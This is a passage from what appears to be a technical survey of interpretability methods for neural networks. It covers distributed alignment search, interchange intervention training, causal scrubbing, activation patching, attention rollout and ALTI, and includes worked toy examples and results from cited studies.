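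The definition of constructive abstraction needs adjusting here because rotated directions share neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat the rotated coordinates as the network's variables and apply the usual definition to those. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that the work introducing these distributed swaps did not define a matching notion of abstraction, and provides one.

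Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small feed-forward networks they had trained to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. The table gives the IIA at the first hidden layer of a 16-neuron network, at the largest subspace size they tried. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Proposed variables | DAS | Best neuron groups found by search | Neuron groups closest to the DAS solution |
|---|---|---|---|
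| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A researcher who tested only whole neurons would have rejected the correct algorithm. In the second layer, the score for both equalities fell to 0.57, probably because the network had already combined them. Geiger and colleagues also searched the left-equality directions for the identity of the first object. The score was 0.51, so the network seems to represent the equality relation rather than the objects in it.

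These scores are the best of three runs and come from the same data that trained the rotation. As a check, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could in networks with a hidden layer far larger than the input. A flexible search can therefore find apparent structure in a random network if the hidden layer is large enough.

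A second experiment gives another reason for caution, because a perfect IIA did not settle what the state represented. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Some pairs contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found a perfect alignment (IIA of 1.00) with an algorithm that has one variable for negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. Testing a finer hypothesis then showed that the directions for the second variable split almost perfectly (IIA of up to 0.98) into one part for each word's identity. BERT had stored the two words' identities but had not yet computed the relation between them.

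### Boundless DAS and the price of a product

Later in 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the approach to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was large for this kind of work at the time. A state in Alpaca has 4,096 entries, far too many to try every possible number of coordinates. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns that number along with the rotation. It replaces the zeros and ones in $m$ with a soft window between two movable boundaries, $b_1$ and $b_2$:

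$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - k}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can move the boundaries because the window has soft edges. The temperature $\beta$ shrinks during training, so the edges sharpen until each coordinate is either in or out. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates.

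The task was to say yes if an amount falls within a price range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and otherwise no. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | Variables tested | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
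| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the price range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The left-boundary and two-boundary algorithms clearly did best. IIA can exceed task accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state. The two algorithms are compatible, since the left-boundary algorithm leaves one of the two checks unspecified. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca makes both comparisons and stores the results as separate yes-or-no variables. On questions that Alpaca got wrong, the two-boundary algorithm still reached an IIA of 0.71, which suggests that the model was using much the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer.

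The transfer tests are better evidence than the scores alone. A rotation trained on the range $5.49–$8.49 worked equally well on $2.51–$5.51, with an IIA of about 0.95. Adding irrelevant text before the question, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the IIA by only a few points. On a randomly initialised model of the same design, Boundless DAS reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but its score fell to 0% in every transfer test.

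Wu and colleagues note that a search might fail because the network represents the variable in a non-linear way that a rotation cannot isolate, or because the researcher has not thought of the right algorithm. A successful search is also limited evidence, because other algorithms might fit equally well, and a learned direction can even have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it.

DAS has since become a common tool. Many newer studies learn only the few directions they swap, because a full rotation for one of Alpaca's states has 16.8 million entries. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this smaller form to study how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare syntax across languages. Instead of IIA, that paper measures how far a swap moves probability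 from the base's answer to the source's, which captures partial shifts that IIA would miss. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS to pronouns, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies it to comparisons of quantities.

Boundless DAS does not always find a good alignment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carry digit in arithmetic with four-digit numbers. In two versions of a model, the best swaps produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. Scores were similarly low on the problems used to select the swaps, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had found no good alignment, rather than finding one that failed to transfer.

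### Training a network to follow an algorithm

DAS keeps the network fixed and learns the alignment map. Interchange intervention training does the opposite. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, decide in advance which neurons should stand for which variable, then train the network until swaps have the predicted effect. The loss for one variable is

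$$\sum_{b,\,s}\text{Loss}\Big(\mathcal H\big(b;\ X \leftarrow s\big),\ \mathcal L_\theta\big(b;\ \Pi_X \leftarrow s\big)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The gradient flows back through both the base run and the source run, so each swap updates the weights below the patched state twice. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss reaches zero, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network. The reverse is not true, since the right answer can win without getting all of the probability.

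Another tiny network for "and" illustrates the method. Its two hidden values are $0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$ and $0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and it answers "true" if they sum to more than 1. It gets all four inputs right but fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps, for an IIA of 81.25%. For example, with the base (false, true) and the source (true, false), replacing the base's first hidden value with the source's should give "true", but the sum is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. One training step on one failed swap raised the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowered the threshold slightly. After that, all 32 swaps gave the predicted answer.

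A larger test used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. The test data placed certain digits in corners where they never appeared in the training data.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Standard, with corners swapped between images | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |
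| The same, without swaps between different corners | 0.09% | 16.88% |

The last row is important because interchange intervention training succeeded only when it could move the state for a digit from one corner to another. Such moves expose the network to combinations that are missing from the training images. Swapping corners of the images themselves worked nearly as well, so much of the gain seems to come from training the network to treat all four corners as holding the same kind of thing.

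When networks had to follow commands in a grid world, interchange intervention training raised the share of perfect action sequences from 42% to 66% for new combinations involving size, but only from 0% to 0.3% for new directions. A task about logical relations between sentences showed most clearly that a network can learn to give all the right answers without adopting the algorithm the researcher had in mind. Adding training examples made BERT's answers perfect but left its IIA very low, while interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%.

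### Patching, mediation and causal scrubbing in one framework

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue that most causal methods for studying networks are tests of abstraction, usually with a very simple high-level model. For mediation analysis, the model is a three-variable chain from the input to a component to the output. If this chain, which has no arrow bypassing the component, is an abstraction of the network, then the component carries the whole effect. (Their "indirect effect" is the noising effect when the unpatched input is the clean one.) Path patching also fits this account, as an interchange intervention whose inserted values come from runs that are themselves patched.

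When researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it, the high-level model has an input, an output and a switch that represents whether the rest of the network is disabled. The network behaves normally when the switch is off, and only the behaviour under study should remain when it is on.

This translation between methods doesn't change any of the effects that a mediation study measures, but it makes clear that the study doesn't show which aspects of a component's activity matter or what they mean. The middle variable in the chain is just that activity under another name.

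Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, comes closer to a full test of an algorithm. The researcher again proposes an algorithm and matches parts of the network to its variables. The method replaces each part's activity with activity from a random input on which the matching variable has the same value. On the base A, A, B, C, the state for the left equality could come from D, D, F, G, because the first two objects match there too. Connections that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get values from any random input. The procedure works backwards from the output, treating the inputs to each replaced part in the same way, until it has intervened on every connection. The score is the proportion of the network's performance that remains.

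Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose replacements and never intervenes on the algorithm's variables, so in their framework it reduces to the same model with a switch. In the example, scrubbing inserts a state with the same left equality and tests whether the answer stays false, while an interchange intervention can insert the opposite value and test whether the answer becomes true. Scrubbing is stricter, however, in that it tests all parts of the hypothesis at once, whereas researchers often measure IIA one variable at a time.

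### Sorting inputs by where an algorithm works

An IIA of 0.78 is hard to interpret because the algorithm might be slightly wrong for every input, or exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for distinguishing these cases. The method keeps only the inputs that the network gets right, chooses a candidate alignment, and draws a graph with one point for each input. Two points are connected if swapping the variable between those inputs gives the predicted answer in both directions. The method then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so the search starts from well-connected inputs and adds others one by one. A classifier then learns to predict which group a new input belongs to.

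Their simplest example is a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to compute

$$(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$$

where each $o$ is a true-or-false comparison between two symbols. Using DAS, they found a state that seemed to represent the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph separated the inputs by whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true. In the group where it was false, the answer is simply $o_3$, so a state containing only $o_3$ would look like a perfect representation of the answer. We can check that this explains the score. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, such a state would give an IIA of 0.81.

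The split pointed to "$o_1$ and $o_2$" as a missing variable. Li and colleagues added it to the algorithm and repeated the procedure on an earlier, imperfect alignment for that variable, which revealed $o_1$ as a separate component. They recovered the whole formula in two rounds. They could also rule out "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)", which always gives the same answers as the recovered formula but has different intermediate steps.

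The method also worked on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had not been trained for the purpose. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. Most of the well-connected group involved the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis mostly failed for those in the middle. A classifier that used only the position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder selected inputs with an IIA of 98%, so whether the hypothesis holds for an input depends on more than position.

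The last case is less convincing. Li and colleagues trained a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B to represent the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and time zone. The IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. They concluded that the subspace distinguishes a few major languages but does not represent language in general. However, swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace that had no effect would also score highly. This objection does not apply to the Gemma result, because its well-connected group contains several different positions and swaps between them should change the answer. A high score within a group is therefore good evidence only if the algorithm predicts different answers for different swaps. The method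 also requires a candidate algorithm, and Li and colleagues have tried it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

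## One small network measured in all three ways

Researchers have mostly tested rollout, mediation and causal abstraction on different models and tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. With a network small enough to work through by hand, we can apply all three to the same computation. The untrained network below is made up for illustration, with weights that keep the arithmetic simple. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) recommended building toy models with redundant parts, like this one, to develop methods that can find such parts.

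### The network

The input has three positions. The first holds a token whose value vector is zero. The second holds a token that carries a number $x$, either 0 or 1. The third has no content of its own, and the network produces its output there.

Two identical attention heads, A and B, operate at the final position. Each gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token, 0.1 to the token carrying $x$, and nothing to the final position itself. (A real softmax never gives exactly zero, but it can come very close.) These weights are the same whatever $x$ is. The value at the second position is $10x$, so each head outputs

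$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10x = x$$

The heads write to separate entries of the residual stream. If $p$ is the output of head A and $q$ the output of head B, an MLP then returns the larger of the two:

$$y = \max(p, q) = p + \operatorname{ReLU}(q - p)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Since both heads output $x$, the network outputs $x$.

The empty first token is the most realistic part of the example, though it may look contrived. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the marker at the start of the text. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that seems to act only after an apostrophe. The rest of the time it attends to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector.

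The exact duplication is less realistic. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown a large language model with several components that are all active at once and each sufficient on its own. Usually each component adds something measurable. Backup heads come closer, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for only about 70% of the loss. Effects in real models are therefore less clear-cut than the zeros and ones below.

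### Attention

Averaging two identical heads changes nothing, so the final position's attention weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The residual adjustment halves them and gives the other half to the final position itself:

$$0.5\,(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 0.5\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.45,\ 0.05,\ 0.5)$$

These are both the rollout scores and the flow scores, because this network has only one layer and, as Abnar and Zuidema note, the two methods agree in the first layer. The token $x$ has the lowest score, although it is the only one whose content affects the output. The empty token scores nine times as high, and the final position, which is also empty, scores higher still.

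Kobayashi and colleagues weight attention by the size of the value vectors. When $x = 1$, this reverses the ranking of the first two tokens, giving the empty token a contribution of 0 and $x$ a contribution of 1. When $x = 0$, both contributions are 0, although changing $x$ would still change the output.

Although the heads copy nothing from the empty token, it affects the output by taking up attention. If we deleted it, each head would give all its weight to $x$, and for $x = 1$ the network would output 10 instead of 1. Barbero and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 7B. When they removed the start marker, attention became more evenly spread, and a small change to the prompt, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", had a much larger effect on the vectors at other positions.

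### Mediation

Let the clean input have $x = 1$ and the corrupted input $x = 0$. The total effect is then $1 - 0 = 1$. For head A, the four possible runs are:

| | Head A at its corrupted value | Head A at its clean value |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(1, 0) = 1 |
| Clean input | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(1, 1) = 1 |

The denoising effect is 1, the difference along the top row, and the noising effect is 0, the difference along the bottom row. Head B gives the same results. Each head therefore seems to carry the whole effect or none of it, depending on the direction of the patch. The two results differ because the heads interact.

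Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate, because either head is enough to produce the output. Denoising one head at a time finds both heads, while noising one at a time finds neither. A milder version of this difference occurs in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of 0.294 for name mover head 9.9.

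Patching both heads together gives an effect of 1 in either direction, because $x$ has no other route to the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) calls a set of states a cut if the output depends on the input only through those states. Patching all of a cut reproduces the total effect, but patching part of it may not. The paper defines cuts for the residual stream, but the same reasoning applies to this pair of heads.

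In one of their examples, a small Qwen model reads two versions of a film review that differ in two words. Patching the state at either word in an early layer moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. The two parts roughly added up there, but they don't here, and the reason is the way the MLP combines them. Suppose it returned the average of $p$ and $q$, or the smaller of the two:

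| The MLP returns | Noising one head | Denoising one head | Patching both heads, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the larger | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| the smaller | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three networks output $x$ and have the same attention weights, so we can't distinguish them by their ordinary behaviour or by rollout. We can distinguish them by patching one head in both directions.

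Patching only the attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did, has no effect here, whether we patch one head or both, because the weights are the same in the two runs. The output still depends on the weights, and would double if each head gave $x$ a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

Attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient instead of running the patched network, fails in a different way. In the clean run, $q - p$ is 0, the point where the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. Software usually sets the slope there to 0. The estimated noising effect is then 1 for head A and 0 for head B, although the heads are identical and the true effect is 0 for both.

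### Causal abstraction

The simplest algorithm for this task has one variable. It sets $V = x$ and then outputs $V$. We can first align $V$ with the output of head A. If the base input has $x = b$ and the source has $x = s$, the algorithm predicts $s$ after the swap, while the network outputs $\max(s, b)$. There are four ordered pairs of inputs:

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Output with head A patched | Output with both heads patched |
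|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping head A alone fails when the base is 1 and the source is 0. Head A then outputs 0, but head B still outputs 1, so the network outputs 1. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 3 in 4 for head A alone and 4 in 4 for both heads together.

The two middle rows repeat the mediation experiments. Putting a source of 1 into a base of 0 is denoising, and putting a source of 0 into a base of 1 is noising. Tanyel and Ayvaz make the general point that, on tasks like theirs, IIA applies a threshold to the same output that a mediation study measures. In this network every effect is 0 or 1, so

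$$\text{IIA} = \frac{2 + \text{denoising effect} + \text{noising effect}}{4}$$

Even aligning $V$ with the empty token would score 2 in 4, because in the first and last rows the base and the source are the same input and any patch gives the right answer. Head A's score of 75% is therefore only halfway between that of an irrelevant state and a perfect match.

Head A still represents $x$, since its output equals $x$ on every input. The earlier swap failed because the algorithm has one copy of $x$ and the network has two. A second algorithm could set $V_1 = x$ and $V_2 = x$ and output 1 if either of them is 1. If we align $V_1$ with head A and $V_2$ with head B, every swap gives the predicted answer, including the one that failed before. Both algorithms describe the network accurately, but the one-variable version leaves out the redundancy.

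### What each number measures

None of these numbers is wrong, but each is the answer to a different question:

| Result | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow: 0.45 for the empty token, 0.05 for $x$ | Where do the heads attend most? | The empty token |
| Noising one head: 0 | Does the output need this head while the other one works? | No |
| Denoising one head: 1 | Is this head's clean value enough to restore the output? | Yes |
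| Patching both heads: 1 | Does the whole effect pass through the two heads? | Yes |
| Patching the attention weights: 0 | Does changing $x$ affect the output by changing where the heads attend? | No |
| IIA for one head: 3 in 4 | Can we treat this head as the only place where the network stores $x$? | No |
| IIA for both heads: 4 in 4 | Can we treat the two heads together as a single variable? | Yes |

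It is a mistake to use one row's result to answer another row's question. For example, the score of 0.45 doesn't mean that the output depends on the empty token, and the noising effect of 0 doesn't mean that head A does nothing.

### Four disputes

Attention does not track dependence in this network, but we chose the value vectors to produce that result. How often trained networks behave this way and whether a better measure of attention would fix the problem are empirical questions.

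**Does an effect belong to one part?** Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, but it seems absurd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Noising one head at a time leads to the same conclusion about heads A and B, that neither has an effect. We could attribute the effect to the pair, but only because we already know which two heads belong together.

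**Does a patch show normal operation?** On every real input $p = q$, so $\operatorname{ReLU}(q - p)$ is zero, the output is $p$, and head B has no influence. When we denoise head B, its entire effect passes through a neuron that is silent on real inputs. The same neuron restores the output when we noise head A. One could reasonably call this a backup mechanism and count it as part of how the network works. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching part of a state can change the output by activating a dormant pathway, which makes that part seem to represent something the model does not read from it. The small "and" network that Geiger and colleagues used to illustrate interchange intervention training raises a similar problem, because one of its failed swaps produces an internal state that no input could produce.

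**What makes a match informative?** The perfect score for both heads is weak evidence for the one-variable algorithm, because any network that copies $x$ correctly would score 4 in 4 at any cut, however it works internally. Patching a cut always makes a network answer as it would on the source input, which is also what this algorithm predicts. The two-variable algorithm is harder to match, since a network that returned the smaller or the average of the two outputs would fail its test. The choice of alignment map matters too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

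## Does attention flow show what the output depends on?

Rollout and flow ranked the toy network's tokens wrongly because we had put an empty value vector where most of the attention went. Trained networks are less contrived, but both methods still simplify them heavily. They give attention and the residual connection equal weight, average the heads, and leave out the value vectors, the MLPs and the normalisation steps. They also produce the same scores whichever answer we want to explain, and they take the attention weights as given. Researchers have removed most of these simplifications, and the resulting methods usually do better in tests, but taking the attention weights as given has proved the hardest to avoid.

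### The even split

Rollout assumes that attention supplies half of every new vector. After 12 layers, the part of a token's original vector carried only by the residual connections would make up $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.02%, of the vector at that position. If attention supplied only a tenth of each new vector, that part would be $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. The scores therefore depend heavily on attention's assumed share, which nobody measured.

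In BERT, the true share of attention seems to be well below half. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) cites later work by Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that the heads had a relatively small impact compared with the residual connection. It also cites Brunner and colleagues, who could recover a token's identity with high accuracy from the vector at its position, using only a learned linear map. We would not expect this if the vector had kept almost no information about the token.

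Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace the fixed half with a separate share $\lambda_t$ for each layer $t$:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t W_t$$

They estimate $\lambda_t$ from the vectors that the attention and residual branches carry in ordinary runs. To test the result, they used gradients and blanked-out tokens to measure how much each position in a text influences the output, then compared these measurements with the rollout scores. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the two was 0.62 for rollout without a residual connection and 0.09 for rollout with the estimated $\lambda_t$. Rollout with the usual even split did about as badly as rollout without a residual connection.

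This is good evidence that the even split is wrong and that a better one exists. But Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged over many texts to explain why models favour some positions, so their result doesn't show that rollout with the right shares would pick out "key" rather than "cabinets" in a particular sentence.

### Sinks and the pull towards the first token

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content, such as the first token in GPT-type language models. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that models that also process images have further sinks on visual tokens with little information. Diffusion language models fill in a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *One Token Is Enough* reports that their sinks move between steps and often fall on mask tokens or white space. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*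 (2026) found that the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time in the image generator SD3.

Rollout counts all the attention on a sink, even where the sink adds almost nothing. Some sinks matter, like the start marker in Gemma 7B, but intervening on the sinks in SD3 did not reduce image quality. *BOS Summary* lists several methods that steer a model by changing how much attention its sink receives.

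Theories about what sinks do also differ. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reviews proposals that sinks act as a constant bias, prevent too much information from being squeezed into one vector, or give the model a stable coordinate system. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that they may keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar. A high attention weight on the first token is consistent with all these theories, and also with a sink that has no effect on the output.

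Decoders have a second problem, which would exist even without sinks, because rollout accumulates on the first token. Take the earlier example of three tokens that spread their attention evenly, but with 12 layers. The last position's rollout scores then depend on how much of each new vector comes from attention:

| Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
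| All | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Half | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| One tenth | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the pattern in the top row holds for any decoder with attention alone and bounded weight matrices. The score of every token except the first shrinks exponentially as layers are added. The proof relies on the softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every position keeps some link to the first. Letting each position attend only to a window of recent tokens slows the shrinking but doesn't prevent it.

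Real models do not show this collapse, and Wu and colleagues did not explain why. Herasimchyk and colleagues resolve the discrepancy with a theorem about the sum of the shares, $\sum_t \lambda_t$. If the sum stays finite as the network gets deeper, each token keeps some weight in the vector at its own position, but if it grows without limit, all the weight ends up on the first token. Any fixed share, including one half, makes the sum grow without limit, so it leads to collapse in a deep enough network. The theorem concerns infinite depth and doesn't show that the shares in real models would have a finite sum.

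At ordinary depths, the causal mask raises the scores of early tokens, while the residual connection and position encodings that favour nearby tokens raise the scores of recent ones. The scores are typically high at both ends and lower in the middle, as in the bottom row of the table. Herasimchyk and colleagues think this helps to explain why language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text.

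Abnar and Zuidema treated attention flow's tendency to favour early tokens as a bias to remove. Metzger and colleagues also corrected attention flow for position, though they describe the bias as favouring tokens that the model predicted later. The measured profiles suggest that the tendency to favour early tokens partly reflects real influence, because these tokens affect the output more than those in the middle. Correcting for position can therefore remove some real influence along with the bias.

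### When every position gets the same scores

Biccari and colleagues studied a related effect that occurs in encoders too. As depth increases, the rows of the rollout matrix become more alike, so the scores depend less and less on which output position we ask about. They measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j \big|R_{ij} - R_{kj}\big|$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the rollout score of input token $j$ for output position $i$. The coefficient is half the difference between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 1 if two rows have no tokens in common and 0 if all the rows are identical.

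The two-layer example used earlier to introduce rollout shows how the coefficient shrinks. The first matrix has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), so $\kappa = 0.4$. The second has rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), so $\kappa = 0.2$. Their product has rows (0.68, 0.32) and (0.60, 0.40), so $\kappa = 0.08$. Each row of the product is a weighted average of the first matrix's rows, so the product's rows are closer together than those of the first matrix.

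In general, the coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. Biccari and colleagues also prove that every row lies close to the average row $v$. With $d$ tokens,

$$\sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; 2\,\frac{d-1}{d}\,\kappa(R)$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.001, no row differs from the average by more than 0.002 in total. The even split limits how fast $\kappa$ can shrink, because with many tokens a single layer's coefficient cannot be much below one half. The bound also doesn't guarantee that $\kappa$ reaches zero, because the coefficients of later layers could approach 1.

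In the networks that Biccari and colleagues trained, it fell very quickly. The task was to predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token for each:

| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | Share of variance in age explained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.698 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.689 |

With 20 layers, rollout gives nearly the same scores for all 72 output positions, although the network predicts age about as well as a shallow one. To explain a classifier that reads a single position, a researcher needs only one row of $R$, but in a deep network that row may contain almost nothing specific to that position.

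The shared row can take any form. In the theorem by Wu and colleagues, it puts all its weight on the first token. In the age models, it stayed fairly close to an even spread, at a distance of 0.13 to 0.16 out of a maximum just below 2. The distance was about 0.018 for untrained networks with random weights, so training changed which measurements attract attention. Biccari and colleagues did not compare the Dobrushin coefficients of trained and untrained networks, so their results don't show whether training speeds up the contraction.

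They also compared the rollout ranking with one from a gradient-based method that approximates Shapley values. The two methods shared on average 50% to 78% of their top six variables, depending on depth, compared with about 8% expected by chance, but the rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. Rollout may have found some of the strongest variables, but the rest of its ranking was almost unrelated to the gradient-based one. The study used one medical dataset and three training runs per depth. A second dataset, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT, showed the same contraction and somewhat better agreement.

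### From weights to vectors

Averaging attention weights across heads hides cases where the heads have opposite effects. In the IOI circuit, the name movers and the negative name movers both attend to "Mary", but the name movers raise the score for that name and the negative name movers lower it. The average counts both groups as support for "Mary". To see that they partly cancel, we have to add up the vectors they copy.

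Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the lengths of these vectors in 2020, and a year later they added the residual connection and the normalisation step. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, the contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ is then the vector

$$T_i(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\Big(\sum_{h} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W_V^{h} W_O^{h} \;+\; \mathbb 1[j=i]\,x_i\Big) L$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $\sigma_i$ is the scaling factor that the normalisation step used in that run, and $L$ is the linear part of that step. Apart from a constant, these vectors add up exactly to the output $y_i$ of the attention block. Their lengths can replace the attention weights in rollout. An empty token then scores zero, opposing heads cancel, and the residual connection gets whatever share it has in that run.

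Length still ignores direction, so a long vector can score highly even if other tokens cancel most of it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore measure how close each vector comes to the total. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), uses

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

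where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. They avoid the usual squared distance because a few entries in these models are extremely large and would dominate it. The contributions sum to 1 for each position, and ALTI multiplies them across layers as rollout does.

Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors below, which add up to (4, 0):

| Token | Vector | Share by length | Share by ALTI |
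|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 38% | 67% |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 43% | 33% |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 19% | 0% |

Ranking the tokens by vector length puts token 2 first, although token 3 cancels part of token 2's vector. ALTI puts token 1 first because token 1's vector points the same way as the total. But ALTI also gives token 3 a score of zero, even though removing it would change the total to (4, 1). If a later layer uses the second entry of the total, the output could depend on token 3.

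### The MLP and the choice of answer

The MLP is harder to include because its nonlinear function mixes the tokens' contributions, and there is no unique way to divide the output among them. Suppose a neuron computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$ and two tokens supply $p = 1$ and $q = 1$. The neuron outputs 1, but it would output 0 with either token alone, so crediting each token with half is a convention.

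GlobEnc (Modarressi and colleagues, 2022) combines the vector lengths with rollout and adds the normalisation step that follows the MLP. Ferrando and colleagues tried the same addition in ALTI and found that it made almost no difference. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate vector for each input token throughout the network, instead of reducing it to one number per layer, and splits the MLP's output with a linear approximation. It also passes the vectors through the final classifier, so each token gets a positive or negative score for each possible answer.

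Rollout, vector lengths and ALTI lack this last step. After "The key to the cabinets", all three give the same scores whether we ask about "is" or "are". Gradients can also connect attention to a chosen answer, and Abnar and Zuidema had already suggested adding them. In the best-known version, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf pass a relevance score backwards from the chosen answer through every component of the network. At each layer, they multiply the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, set negative values to zero, average over heads and add the identity matrix. They then multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

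Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out that the backward pass needs its own rules, which limits the architectures it works on. Their maximum-flow method needs only the weights and their gradients. Both methods discard negative values, so if "cabinets" pushes the model towards "are", it may get no score in an explanation of "is". Gradients can also be nearly zero where a larger change would have a big effect, a weakness that also affects attribution patching.

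### Why attention fell where it did

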